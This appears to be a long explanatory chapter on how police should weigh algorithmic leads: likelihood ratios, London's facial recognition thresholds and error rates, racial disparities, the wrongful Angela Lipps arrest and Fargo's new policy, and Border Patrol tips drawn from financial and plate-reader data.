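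Police rarely have just one piece of evidence, and odds are the easiest way to combine several. Odds of 1 to 4 mean one chance of being right for every four of being wrong, a probability of 20%. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often that evidence turns up when the suspicion is right than when it is wrong. In the million-person example, the middle setting flags 80% of threats and 0.5% of others, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 80 / 0.5, or 160. It raises starting odds of about 1 to 10,000 to 160 to 10,000, which is the same 1.6% probability as before. A flag at the high setting would multiply the odds by 2,500.

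Suppose a camera in a railway station flags a passer-by who looks like a fugitive. Before the match, the odds that he was the fugitive were 1 to 10,000. The match multiplies them by 1,000, which gives 1 to 10, or about 9%, well below the 20% bar for a stop. Then software at the fugitive's bank sends a separate alert that his card was used at a kiosk in the same station a few minutes earlier. If this alert multiplies the odds by 20, they become 2 to 1, or 67%, and a stop looks reasonable.

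Suppose instead that the bank sent nothing. An analyst took the fugitive's name from the face match, searched for it in a financial database and found suspicious transfers from last spring. The supervisor's screen shows a face match and a financial flag, as before. But the transfers would be in the database whether the man in the station was the fugitive or a stranger who resembled him. They are therefore no evidence of who is on camera, though they may strengthen the case against the fugitive, and the odds are still 1 to 10.

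Someone approving a stop can catch this mistake by asking whether the record would look any different if the camera had filmed somebody else. The kiosk payment probably would, because a fugitive in another town would not be buying coffee there, but the old transfers would look the same. A second face-matching program run on the same blurred picture falls in between. It may add some evidence, but a blur that causes an error in the first program may well cause the same error in the second, so multiplying the two ratios overstates the strength of the evidence.

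Double counting can also happen inside a score. Suppose the odds that a man will be violent at the door are 1 to 50 before anyone considers his old assault conviction, and the conviction multiplies them by five. The correct odds are 1 to 10. If the risk engine has already counted the conviction and the analyst then cites "history of violence" as support for the score, the supervisor in effect multiplies by five twice and gets 1 to 2. The probability seems to have risen from 9% to 33%, above the 20% threshold, without any new evidence. Two commercial databases that copied the same out-of-date tenancy record would produce the same error.

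### The Metropolitan Police's threshold

Live facial recognition in London is a rare case in which outsiders can see both the threshold and the results. Mansfield's team collected the test data in July and August 2022, at four deployments in London and one in Cardiff. Volunteers walked past the cameras about 4,000 times among the crowd. The team replayed the video against a watchlist of 178,000 custody photographs, once with the volunteers' pictures added and once without. The first run measured how often the software recognised volunteers who were on the watchlist, and the second measured how often it matched a volunteer to someone else's photograph.

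| Threshold | Listed volunteers recognised | Unlisted volunteers wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% |
| 0.64 | 79% | none |

The wrong matches look frequent because the watchlist was so long. Each extra photograph could resemble someone by chance, so the false alert rate rises roughly in proportion to the list's length. With adjusted face-detection settings and a watchlist of 10,000, Mansfield expected about one false alert per 6,000 people at a threshold of 0.60, the software's default. He recommended a threshold of 0.60 or above.

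The Metropolitan Police set a higher threshold. *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), the force's public register, lists a minimum of 0.64 for every deployment between 6 January and 16 October, with watchlists of roughly 15,000 to 19,000 pictures. Its rows add up to 295 deployments, about 4.65 million faces and about 2,880 alerts, though a few rows are inconsistent. The force recorded 17 alerts as false, which is about 0.6% of alerts and one for every 270,000 or so faces. It listed about 50 others as true but unconfirmed. Even if all of those were wrong, around 98% of alerts were right, a far higher share than in the force's early trials.

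Wanted people are rare in both crowds, but precision was 1.6% in the million-person example and is about 98% for this system. The difference comes from the false alert rate, which is more than a thousand times lower in London. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards for police in England and Wales, suggests a false alert rate below 1 in 1,000 in most settings. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, most of the 2026 alerts in London would have been wrong.

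The same false alert rate can give very different precision in different places. In Brixton on 17 July, the cameras scanned 28,555 faces and raised 25 alerts. Near Leicester Square on 6 August, they scanned 28,189 and raised one. The force recorded all 26 alerts as true. If the false alert rate had been 1 in 1,000, each deployment would also have produced about 28 false alerts, and precision would have been 47% in Brixton and 3% near Leicester Square.

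In an extreme case, British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations in 18 deployments between February and July and got one alert, which was false, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The trial cost more than £320,000. Its rate of false alerts per face scanned was better than the Metropolitan Police's, even though its only alert was wrong. Either almost nobody on the watchlist walked past or the system missed them, and nobody can tell which from the number of alerts.

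The London figures have the same gap, because the register records false alerts but not wanted people who walk past unrecognised. The best evidence on missed cases is still the 2022 test, in which the software missed 21% of listed volunteers at a threshold of 0.64. If that rate holds on the street, the 2026 deployments missed about 750 wanted people. The real number could be higher, because the laboratory used good photographs taken the same day, whereas custody pictures may be years old.

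The same test suggests that if the force had used 0.60 this year, it might have found about 220 more wanted people and raised about 1,200 more false alerts. About 15% of the extra alerts would have been right, which is below the 20% required if *B* is four times *C*, so on that assumption 0.64 was the better choice. The lower threshold would add between five and six mistaken stops for each extra wanted person found, so someone who thought that catching a rapist was worth six or more mistaken stops would choose 0.60. These estimates are uncertain because the test produced few false alerts, and the street results suggest that the software now makes fewer mistakes than the test implied.

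The register's precision figures measure whether the software picked the right face, but not whether police needed to approach the person. About 1,500 of the alerts in 2026 led to an arrest and about 310 to some other outcome, but more than a third, around 1,050, ended in "no action". The register does not explain why no action was taken.

### One threshold, different groups

A single threshold can produce different error rates for different groups. At 0.56 in Mansfield's test, the software wrongly matched 22 Black volunteers, eight Asian and three white, although white volunteers made 45% of the walks and Black volunteers 29%. At 0.60 and above the difference was no longer statistically significant, but only six or seven people had any false match, so even a real difference would be hard to detect. Mansfield told a parliamentary committee that the bias appeared at low thresholds, which he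 believed police did not use, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*.

BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported that the Metropolitan Police recorded ten false alerts from more than three million faces scanned on the street between September 2024 and September 2025, and that eight of the ten involved Black people. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. Chance alone would produce eight or more alerts involving Black people out of ten about one time in 18 if the share was half, and about one time in 2,400 if it was a quarter. The watchlist also matters, because the more Black faces it contains, the more chances there are for a Black passer-by to resemble one.

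The harm in these ten cases seems to have been small. According to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*, officers did not stop four of the people, spoke briefly to the other six, and arrested none.

A threshold that tests well with a short watchlist may not be safe with a long one, and an average false-alert rate can hide the problem. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports a test in which the National Physical Laboratory replayed the 2022 videos through Corsight's rival software, which scores matches on a different scale. At a threshold of 50 and with a watchlist of 18,000, the laboratory expected one false alert per 1,900 people overall, comfortably within the College of Policing's guideline, but about one per 375 Black women, far outside it. With a watchlist of 1,800, the rate for Black women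 fell to about one in 3,700, and the laboratory judged the same threshold fair. These estimates rest on 21 false alerts from ten volunteers, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

Raising the threshold does not always make outcomes equal across racial groups. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Essex Police paused live facial recognition in March 2026 after a study the force had commissioned. At a threshold high enough to prevent false identifications of Black people, the system missed wanted people who were not Black more often than wanted people who were. This reduced the risk of false arrests, but a Black person on the watchlist was more likely to be caught than a white person. Accuracy tests cannot settle which inequality is worse, so whoever sets the threshold has to decide.

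### Who should set it

A threshold often stays at the vendor's default until someone at the police force changes it. Lungu and Johnson write that vendors or agencies "quietly" set the thresholds that determine when police action begins. The Metropolitan Police are unusually open about theirs. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists watchlist sizes, faces and alerts, much as London's does, but not the threshold, so a reader cannot tell whether a day with few alerts is due to the crowd or the threshold.

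Sometimes there is no threshold. Mansfield tested handheld searches, in which an officer photographs one person and compares the picture with custody records. The software returned the closest faces, however poor the resemblance. He calculated that a threshold of 0.66 would have lost only five correct matches and returned no strangers apart from the twins. In the Metropolitan Police's new trial of handheld searches, the software returns a match only above a threshold informed by independent testing, according to UKNIP's *Met Police launch handheld facial recognition trial in London*. A trained officer must then review the match.

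Engineers are best placed to measure how many true and false alerts each threshold produces, but they have no special authority to judge how many mistaken stops are acceptable for each fugitive caught. Police know more about what happens when they miss someone, but they have a reason to value catches highly and to discount the harm of a stop, which they do not bear. These are reasons to give that judgement to a body that answers to the public, and to publish the threshold with its expected errors. A commander could raise the threshold for a particular operation but would need fresh approval to lower it. The force should also repeat the tests whenever the software, the cameras or the length of the watchlist changes.

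Jorgensen and colleagues tested one way of involving the public. They held a one-day workshop on 13 uses of AI in policing with 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and four academics. Mixed groups rated each use green (deploy with minimal checks), amber (deploy only in specific contexts with rigorous checks) or red (do not deploy), with racial bias as the main concern. They did not set numerical thresholds.

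All three groups whose ratings of live facial recognition were reported chose amber. Their conditions concerned the watchlist more than the software. They wanted police to use the technology only for "high-harm crime" and not for offences such as cannabis use, to check the list for bias, and to be open about who is on it and where the cameras go. These conditions directly affect *B*. A match with someone wanted for rape averts more harm than one with someone wanted for a minor offence, so a single threshold for a mixed list of 18,000 people is bound to be too strict for some entries or too lax for others.

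Predicting whether an individual will reoffend did much worse, and all four groups that rated it chose red. They objected to the idea rather than the error rate, so no threshold would have satisfied them. They doubted that a prediction would prevent any crime and suggested asking what would help the person not to reoffend. In the rule's terms, they thought *B* was close to zero, which pushes the threshold towards 100%. The Bristol and Chicago evidence gives them some support, since neither project could show that its individual scores had prevented harm.

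The workshop's results do not represent public opinion, and Jorgensen and colleagues warn forces and vendors against citing them as community approval. They recruited mainly through the networks of a police race-equality programme, so people who refuse to work with the police were absent. Every group covered the topics in the same order, and one author was also a paid contractor for the Metropolitan Police.

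They also warn against applying the ratings in other countries. Most British officers do not carry guns, and the participants judged the risk of a misidentification with that in mind. Where officers are routinely armed, the same false alert can do far more harm, so a force there that adopted London's 0.64 would be relying on a much smaller *C* than its own.

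## Checking a face match before acting

Even with a carefully set threshold, some matches will be wrong, so someone has to check each one before officers act on it. The London cameras compare passers-by with a list of people the police already want. Detectives often start instead with a picture of an unknown suspect and search a database in which almost nobody has anything to do with the crime. In 2025 a search of this kind led to the arrest of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, for bank frauds in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited.

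### How a face search works

Police submit a picture, called the probe image. Software finds the face in it, corrects for tilt and size, and turns it into a template, a long list of numbers that describes the face. Developers train the software so that pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people usually don't. The software compares the probe's template with the template of every photograph in the database and gives each pair a similarity score. It then produces a candidate list, with the highest-scoring photographs first.

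Unless the force has set a minimum similarity score, somebody will always be at the top of the list of candidates. If the culprit's photograph isn't in the database, the top candidate must be someone else, probably someone who looks a good deal like the culprit.

The same face-match score can mean very different probabilities that a candidate is the culprit, depending on how many people the software searched and how likely the culprit was to be among them. Suppose detectives search a million photographs, one per person, with an even chance that the thief they want is included. The software gives the thief's own photograph a score of at least 0.9 nine times out of ten, and a stranger's only once in 100,000. On average, such a search returns 0.45 photographs of the thief and ten of strangers at that score, so a candidate who scores at least 0.9 has about a 4% chance of being the thief. In a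 county database of 10,000 photographs, with the same even chance that the thief is included, the candidate's chance of being the thief rises to about 82%. If the chance that the thief is in the county database is only one in ten, it falls to about 47%.

The largest databases make this worse. Clearview AI, the American company whose software produced the lead in the Lipps case, holds more than 60 billion images taken from websites and social media, according to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*. If only one stranger's picture in a billion passed a very strict threshold, a search of the whole collection would still return about 60 pictures of strangers. Detectives want a large database because it is also more likely to contain the culprit.

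Nate Freed Wessler, an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) lawyer who litigated an early wrongful arrest case, points out in A&E's *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026) that a wrong match will be a face similar to the suspect's, which "taints the rest of the investigation". The first officer to look would spot a random error, such as a man's face returned for a woman's, so the wrong matches that get through are those that resemble the suspect.

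### Test photographs and street photographs

The best-known accuracy tests come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government laboratory. In its 2018 evaluation, the best programs failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches of a database of about 12 million people, down from 4% in 2014. Most of the pictures were police mugshots, in which people face the camera in good light. Software has improved since then. The 0.2% figure also covers only searches for people who were in the database, so it doesn't measure how often a detective's top candidate is the wrong person.

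Street pictures are harder to match because the camera is often above head height, and the person may be moving, in shadow or wearing a hat. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a face search, listed the problems with his case in ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), including a grainy photograph, bad lighting and a suspect who was not looking at the camera. The complaint also quotes a former Detroit police chief, James Craig, who said that the technology used by itself would misidentify people 96% of the time. His figure was a rough impression, not a measurement, but it doesn't contradict NIST's 0.2%. A program can find nearly everyone who is in the database and still produce mostly wrong leads if the pictures are poor or the culprits are often not in the database.

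The risk of misidentification can also vary by race. Minnesota Lawyer's *ACLU files suit over detention following faulty identification* (2023) cites a 2019 federal study, also by NIST, in which some programs misidentified Black men as much as 100 times as often as white men. The largest differences varied greatly between programs and came from one-to-one checks, like those at a passport gate, so the 100-fold figure doesn't apply directly to a candidate list.

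Police can arrest someone based on a picture that is too poor for facial recognition software. In 2021, police in Minnesota held Kylese Perryman, then 19, for five days over a carjacking and robberies. Hennepin County later stated that its analysts had tried facial recognition but found the images not clear enough to proceed. A detective nevertheless compared surveillance pictures with Perryman's booking photographs and identified him as the suspect. Perryman's lawyers say that he was much taller and slimmer than the suspect, and that his work time sheets and phone data placed him elsewhere. They also say that officials have been "deliberately vague" about who made the mistake, so the county's account may be incomplete. If it is correct, the detective should have taken the software's failure as a warning that the same pictures would be hard for him to judge too.

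### How well people check the list

Police forces often respond to concerns about face recognition software by saying that a trained person reviews its results. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) measured how accurately people do this kind of review. They used the system that Australian officials used to screen passport applications for fraud. Participants saw a face alongside candidates that the software had picked from a large database of passport photographs, and decided whether any of them was the same person. Students were wrong more than half the time for adults' faces and more than 60% of the time for children's.

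The researchers then gave the task to passport officers who used the system every day, and they did no better than the students. Specialist facial examiners with long training beat both groups by 20 percentage points. The officers seem to have learned little from practice alone, perhaps because people who approve a wrong match seldom hear about it. The photographs were of passport quality, which is better than most detectives can expect to have.

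People did worse on these lists than in earlier studies of face matching, partly because the software removes everyone who looks clearly different. The reviewer then has to choose among the people who are hardest to tell apart.

Reviewers also tend to favour an answer they have already been given. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how likely it was that pairs of photographs showed the same person. Some first saw a decision, "same" or "different", and were told that a computer or another human had made it. Others saw no decision. Seeing a decision moved the average rating by a full step on the response scale. The decision's supposed source made no difference, even though the volunteers said they trusted people less than computers at this task.

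The volunteers who saw labels were just as good at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones as those who did not, but the labels changed how alike two faces had to look before a volunteer would call them the same. This suggests that telling a reviewer to concentrate harder would not remove the bias, because the volunteers were already paying attention. Hiding the first answer from the second reviewer would remove it. The volunteers were in a laboratory, with nobody's liberty at stake. A detective might be more careful, but might also be keener to find a suspect after weeks of looking for one.

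### The Angela Lipps case

In April and May 2025, a woman used fake identity cards to take money from banks in Fargo and West Fargo, neighbouring cities in North Dakota. An investigator in West Fargo ran the photograph from one of the fake cards through Clearview. The search returned a picture from Lipps's social media, according to her legal complaint, as described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

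West Fargo's police chief, Pete Nielsen, told KVRR that only two trained officers in his department may use the software (*Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy*). His detectives decided they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone. They gave the lead to Fargo's police, who had asked for it, the department said in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*.

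Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also submitted surveillance photographs of the woman in the bank. They assumed as well that the card was the one used in their own case on 9 May, their chief, Dave Zibolski, said in WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*. But the search had used only the picture on the card, and a fraudster's card may show someone else's face. Even a perfect search would have identified only the person in that picture, who might have been another victim.

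A Fargo detective then compared the surveillance video with Lipps's driving licence photograph and her social media, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed*. He reportedly wrote in court papers that she appeared to match the suspect in facial features, body type and hairstyle. Lipps's lawyers dispute this, saying that her build and features were different. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* reports that they also say she has a neck tattoo and the woman in the footage did not. If the footage shows the woman's neck clearly, the missing tattoo alone should have ruled Lipps out.

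Nobody from the Fargo police contacted Lipps before her arrest. Coen (2026), in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*, gives the department's own dates for what followed:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June 2025 | Fargo police send their investigation to the state's attorney, the local prosecutor |
| 1 July | The prosecutor files charges and a judge issues a warrant |
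| 14 July | Officers arrest Lipps in Tennessee |
| 30 October | She arrives at the jail in Fargo |
| 5 December | The prosecutor tells a Fargo detective that she is in custody |
| 12 December | Her lawyer tells the prosecutor about evidence that may clear her |
| 19 December | A detective interviews her for the first time |
| 23 December | Police and prosecutor agree to drop the charges |

News reports put her time in jail at anywhere from five to six months. By these dates, she spent 108 days in jail in Tennessee and 55 in Fargo, 163 in all, or a little over five months. The Fargo count uses a release date of Christmas Eve, the day after the decision, which most accounts give, including the police chief's in Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026). Coen's timeline has her leaving the Fargo jail on 23 December.

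The face match may not account for all 163 days Lipps spent in custody. She states in her complaint that Tennessee held her while it resolved alleged probation violations from an earlier, unrelated case. Sottile reports in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman for crimes* that Fargo police could not establish whether the probation matter or Lipps's fight against extradition caused the delay. Her lawyers have seen a 14 July email informing North Dakota officers of her arrest. Zibolski said his department did not know she was in the local jail until 5 December. It dropped the case 18 days later.

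Lipps's court-appointed lawyer had obtained bank records of purchases in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. The records don't conclusively prove she was there, since someone else could have used her card, and the police and prosecutor concluded only that it was "not definitive" whether she was involved. But she lived about 1,200 miles away, and nobody has published evidence that she made the journey.

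Fargo's police maintain that they relied on more than the face match. Zibolski told Sottile that investigators took "additional investigative steps independent of AI" before they sent the case to the prosecutor. In its answer to Lipps's lawsuit, the city also said that police had used facial recognition alongside other methods, and it denied that the detective, Lucas Heck, had presented Lipps as positively identified. It is still unclear what the other steps were, apart from comparing photographs.

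That comparison adds little. The software had picked Lipps because she resembled the face on the card. If the card carried the fraudster's picture, the licence photograph of any woman the search returned would probably have resembled the woman in the video, whether or not she was guilty. Body type and hairstyle were new information, since a face search doesn't use them, but many women share both. The bank records were a better check because they would have differed depending on whether Lipps had gone to Fargo or stayed at home.

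The prosecutor dismissed the charges but can file them again, and Fargo's interim chief has said this could still happen. Lipps sued the city and Heck for $10 million in September 2026. One of her lawyers said the authorities had never formally cleared her (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*). The city has asked the court to dismiss the suit (Electric 94.9, 2026, *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit*).

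Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, Florida, alleges in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that a face search wrongly identified him as a man who had tried to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, on the other side of the state. Wessler counts 14 known wrongful arrests from face searches in the United States, and Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group, counts at least 16. Wessler thinks the true number is much higher, because police often don't tell judges or defence lawyers that they used the technology. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches police run.

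### Would Fargo's new policy have stopped it?

The city has admitted that its police had no written policy on facial recognition and no in-house training at the time, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. Zibolski issued a temporary order on 20 March 2026. Five days later the Fargo Police Department adopted a full policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026). Its rules follow a case from the first request until it reaches the prosecutor, so the Lipps investigation can be checked against each rule in turn.

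A detective must first review the case with a supervisor, who may approve a search for an unknown suspect in a felony or serious misdemeanour if other ways of identifying the person have failed or run out. This requirement would probably have changed nothing, because the frauds were felonies, the suspect was unknown, and a reasonable supervisor would have approved the search.

Detectives should then submit every probe image from the incident. This rule addresses the first wrong assumption. When Fargo police sent their surveillance photographs to North Dakota's state intelligence centre in March 2026, the centre returned other possible suspects. If detectives had seen those names in May 2025, they would have had less reason to settle on Lipps. But the new names are also only leads, and the word "should" still allows a detective to leave pictures out.

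Detectives may send searches only to approved centres run by the state or federal government, and may not use another police department's system or a private company's. The rule would have prevented this arrest, because Fargo could not have used West Fargo's lead. It does much less to prevent similar arrests, because a state centre that searched the same picture from the fake card could have returned a different innocent woman. Zibolski's reason for the rule was that his department doesn't know how West Fargo runs its system. That is a fair concern, and the state centre's staff are trained in facial recognition. But West Fargo's detectives were also trained, and they declined to seek charges on the same lead.

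The next rule is that a result is only a lead and can never be the sole basis for an arrest or probable cause, the level of suspicion that an American arrest warrant requires. Almost everybody involved already accepted this rule. A Clearview spokeswoman told A&E that its software "generates leads", and Lipps's complaint notes that both West Fargo and the state banned sole reliance on a match, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. The word "sole" makes the rule weak, because a detective who has looked at a licence photograph and written down "body type" can claim in good faith to have something besides the match.

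The detective must also record what else supports the identification, such as interviews, phone data, bank records or a review of open social media accounts. Phone data or bank records would probably have cleared Lipps. But a Fargo detective did look at her social media, and this form would count that as an additional step. The policy would be stronger if it required evidence that could distinguish the offender from a lookalike. Posts that showed Lipps in Tennessee on 9 May would qualify, but her profile picture would not, because a lookalike's picture would also resemble the offender.

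Finally, before the case goes to the prosecutor, a supervisor must make sure that detectives have taken or attempted "all practical investigative steps" and that independent evidence supports the match. Of all the rules, this one had the best chance of catching the error, whichever system had produced the lead. Zibolski said that a supervisor might have told the detectives to "try A, B or C" first. One obvious step is to check whether a suspect who lives in another state had travelled to the scene of the crime. The police had time to do this, because the arrest came six weeks after they sent off the file.

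The policy sets no minimum quality for probe images and doesn't require a second person to compare the faces. It recommends, but doesn't require, training on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output and look less hard for evidence against it. The experiments on passport officers and labelled pairs give little reason to expect training to be enough. The policy also doesn't address what happened after the arrest. To address that, Fargo's detectives now check the jail's booking list every day for names from their cases. If they had done so in October, they could have learned five weeks earlier that Lipps was in the jail.

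### When the match outranks the documents

Officers of the deportation agency ICE use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to scan people's faces in the street. Fargo's policy treats a match as the weakest evidence in the file, but ICE may rank it above other evidence. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in 2025 that ICE officials had told him an apparent match was a "definitive" determination of a person's status. By his account, an officer may ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app identifies the person as an alien. Laperruque cites the statement as a sign that software can now override genuine evidence.

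Thompson was passing on what officials had told him, and only the written instructions to officers would settle what the rule is. Officers also have a sensible reason not to treat a birth certificate as conclusive. It has no photograph, so it can't show that the holder is the person named on it, and people do forge and borrow documents.

That is a reason to check the certificate, but it doesn't justify ignoring it. An officer could ask the office that issued it or question the holder about the details. If the app has confused a citizen with a foreigner who looks like her, a second scan may well repeat the mistake, and her papers may be the only evidence she has with her that doesn't depend on her face. Under the rule Thompson describes, a wrong match would stand however much evidence she produced. Officers scanning faces on the street also have less time than Fargo's detectives had, so documents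 they can read on the spot are more useful.

### Four checks, in order

An officer who has to approve action on a face match can do the checks in this order. The first two need only the pictures and a trained colleague. The others can take days and may need a court order, so it makes sense to rule out bad matches first.

1. Look at the probe image before looking at the candidate. Find out where it came from and whose face it is supposed to show. If it comes from a document that the suspect carried, get camera footage of the suspect and compare that instead. If blur, shadow or the angle hides the features that someone would need to compare, the match is worth very little, whatever its score.

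2. Give the pictures to a trained facial examiner who doesn't know the score, the candidate's name or what the first officer concluded. It helps to mix the candidate's photograph with those of several people who look similar, so that the examiner can't guess which one the software chose. Ask for differences as well as similarities, including scars, tattoos and the shape of the ears. "Can't tell" has to be an acceptable answer, and it should count as a failure to confirm the match.

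3. Find out where the candidate was at the time. Start with where the person lives and works, then look at bank and phone records if the law allows. If the candidate lives far from the scene, the police should have evidence of the journey before they ask for a warrant. When officers have already stopped someone in the street, they can ask the person and check the answer. An alibi that nobody has looked for doesn't count as the absence of one.

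4. Look for a link to the crime that would exist even if nobody had run the search. Wessler says that police in the Lipps case had the culprit's fingerprints and DNA. Comparing either with Lipps's would have tested the match in a way that no photograph could. A witness who picks the candidate out of a set of photographs is weaker support than it seems, because the software chose that face for its likeness to the culprit and the witness may be choosing it for the same reason. If there is no independent link, the match remains a lead, and detectives can go on investigating the person but should not make an arrest.

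## Checking financial records, travel patterns, plate reads and addresses

A face match comes with two photographs that an officer can compare. Other leads often reach the officer as one sentence, such as a warning that a driver may be carrying drugs, while the evidence stays with a bank, a federal agency or a camera company. How much anyone can check before acting depends on the kind of record. An officer can reread a number plate in seconds but usually cannot see a bank statement at the roadside.

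### What an unusual bank record can show

The raw evidence behind a financial flag is a list of transactions, each with a date, an amount and usually the name of whoever paid or received the money. Banks, card companies and money-transfer firms hold these lists. American banks must also send the Treasury reports of large cash transactions and of activity they find suspicious, and law enforcement agencies can search those reports. A suspicious activity report records a bank's doubts about a customer and doesn't establish that the customer did anything wrong. Investigators can also get a customer's records from the bank, often without a warrant. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* traces this warrantless access to *United States v. Miller*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about bank records.

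Most patterns that look like drug money also have ordinary explanations. Frequent cash deposits may come from a market stall or from tips. Regular transfers to another state may go to a supplier or to a daughter at college, and a seasonal worker may earn most of a year's money in three months and then drive home with it. The amounts alone can't distinguish these cases from drug dealing, so someone has to find out who paid and for what.

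The usual wording of a financial flag can make weak evidence sound strong. Suppose that 20 of a bank's 10,000 customers sell drugs, and that 15 of those 20 make frequent cash deposits and send money out of state. An analyst can truthfully say that this pattern is common among drug dealers. But if 3% of the other customers, about 300 people, do the same, fewer than 5% of the people who fit the pattern are dealers. The share is this low because dealers are as rare here as real threats were in the earlier examples.

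### The stop of Kyle Olson

At about 9.30 one night in May 2026, Kyle William Olson was driving through Montana on Interstate 90. He told 404 Media that he worked on a licensed cannabis farm in California and was taking cannabis from there to his home in Wisconsin. Sergeant James Beck of the Montana Highway Patrol, who was in a parked police car with a colleague, pulled out and stopped him. Body camera footage shows Beck telling Olson that his plate was "a little bit obstructed" and adding, "that's our reason for stopping you". In his report, Beck blamed a tinted cover and the luggage holder.

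The officers made Olson get out, tested his blood and charged him with driving under the influence. The authorities later charged him with possessing marijuana with intent to distribute. He had edibles, cuttings and butane hash oil in the car.

The plate was only one reason for the stop. During discovery, when the prosecution hands over its evidence to the defence, Olson received a document from the Department of Homeland Security, which Landymore (2026), in *Federal Agents Are Secretly Monitoring Americans' Financial Transactions*, calls a "memorandum of investigation". Matthew Phelps, a Border Patrol agent on a Predictive Intelligence Targeting Team in Spokane, Washington, wrote it. These teams search restricted databases for people who may be worth stopping and pass their names to local police. 404 Media identified a second team in Laredo, Texas. The Border Patrol has 20 sectors, and its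 parent agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), would not say whether others have teams.

Phelps wrote that he had found signs of "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". According to Gizmodo, he also looked at Olson's earlier arrests and criminal history and passed the information to Beck as part of what he called "general interdiction efforts". Beck wrote that Phelps "had identified a vehicle that had indicators of possible narcotics trafficking", as quoted in The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data*.

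Phelps described a man's money, whereas Beck described a vehicle. An officer who hears about a vehicle with "indicators" of trafficking could reasonably think that someone had watched it being loaded or had seen it at a known drug house. Neither description mentions a transaction, an amount or a date. Unless Phelps told Beck more, Beck could check the number plate but not the reason he was looking for it.

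CBP declined to say what financial activity it monitors or whether it obtains warrants for the data. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, notes in *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* that the agency has also refused to say how it got the records. CBP said that its work follows the law and its privacy rules, and that revealing its methods could compromise investigations and put agents at risk.

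One correct tip is poor evidence about the rest. Olson did have cannabis in his car, enough for prosecutors to allege that he meant to distribute it. In an NPR interview published as WVIA's *A look at the secretive unit inside Department of Homeland Security*, Mary Louise Kelly put it to Joseph Cox, the reporter who broke the story, that the tip had worked. Cox called this "an absolutely fair criticism" but answered that the same programme had led police to search an innocent driver in Texas. In the bank example, where more than 95% of flags are wrong, police would still find a dealer now and then. Those successes would lead to charges, which produce the documents that reporters later see.

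The farm job makes the tip harder to assess. If the money that caught Phelps's attention was Olson's pay, the same pattern would presumably fit his co-workers, including those who never took any cannabis home. Phelps could have checked this in minutes by looking up the payer in California's public list of cannabis licences. Finding a licensed employer would have explained the money but not the cannabis in the car, since a Californian licence doesn't allow anybody to take the crop to Wisconsin.

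Beck could not have run that check himself, but he could have asked Phelps which transactions looked wrong, how recent they were and what ordinary explanations Phelps had ruled out. If an analyst can't answer, or isn't allowed to, the officer has only the analyst's opinion and should treat the tip as a hunch.

### Journeys that software finds suspicious

A travel pattern begins with a series of plate reads, each consisting of a photograph, the characters the software detected in it, a time and a place. Tau and Burke found in a November 2025 investigation for the Associated Press that the Border Patrol had been collecting plate reads for about a decade, partly from cameras hidden in roadside barrels and drums. One camera near Phoenix was more than 120 miles from the Mexican border. The agency can also search a nationwide network run by the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), and it had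 access to at least 1,600 Flock cameras in 22 states until Flock paused the arrangement.

The software looks for "abnormal" routes and flags them for an agent to inspect. Drivers have attracted suspicion by using back roads, driving a rental car or making a short trip to the border region. Smugglers, tourists and salespeople all do these things. Tau and Burke could not establish how the software defines an odd route or a quick turnaround, so a deputy who gets a message about "suspicious travel" can't tell how unusual the journey was. Border Patrol agents can sometimes see whether a car is a rental or whether its driver works for a ride-hailing service. That information may explain a strange route, but someone could also treat it as another sign of guilt.

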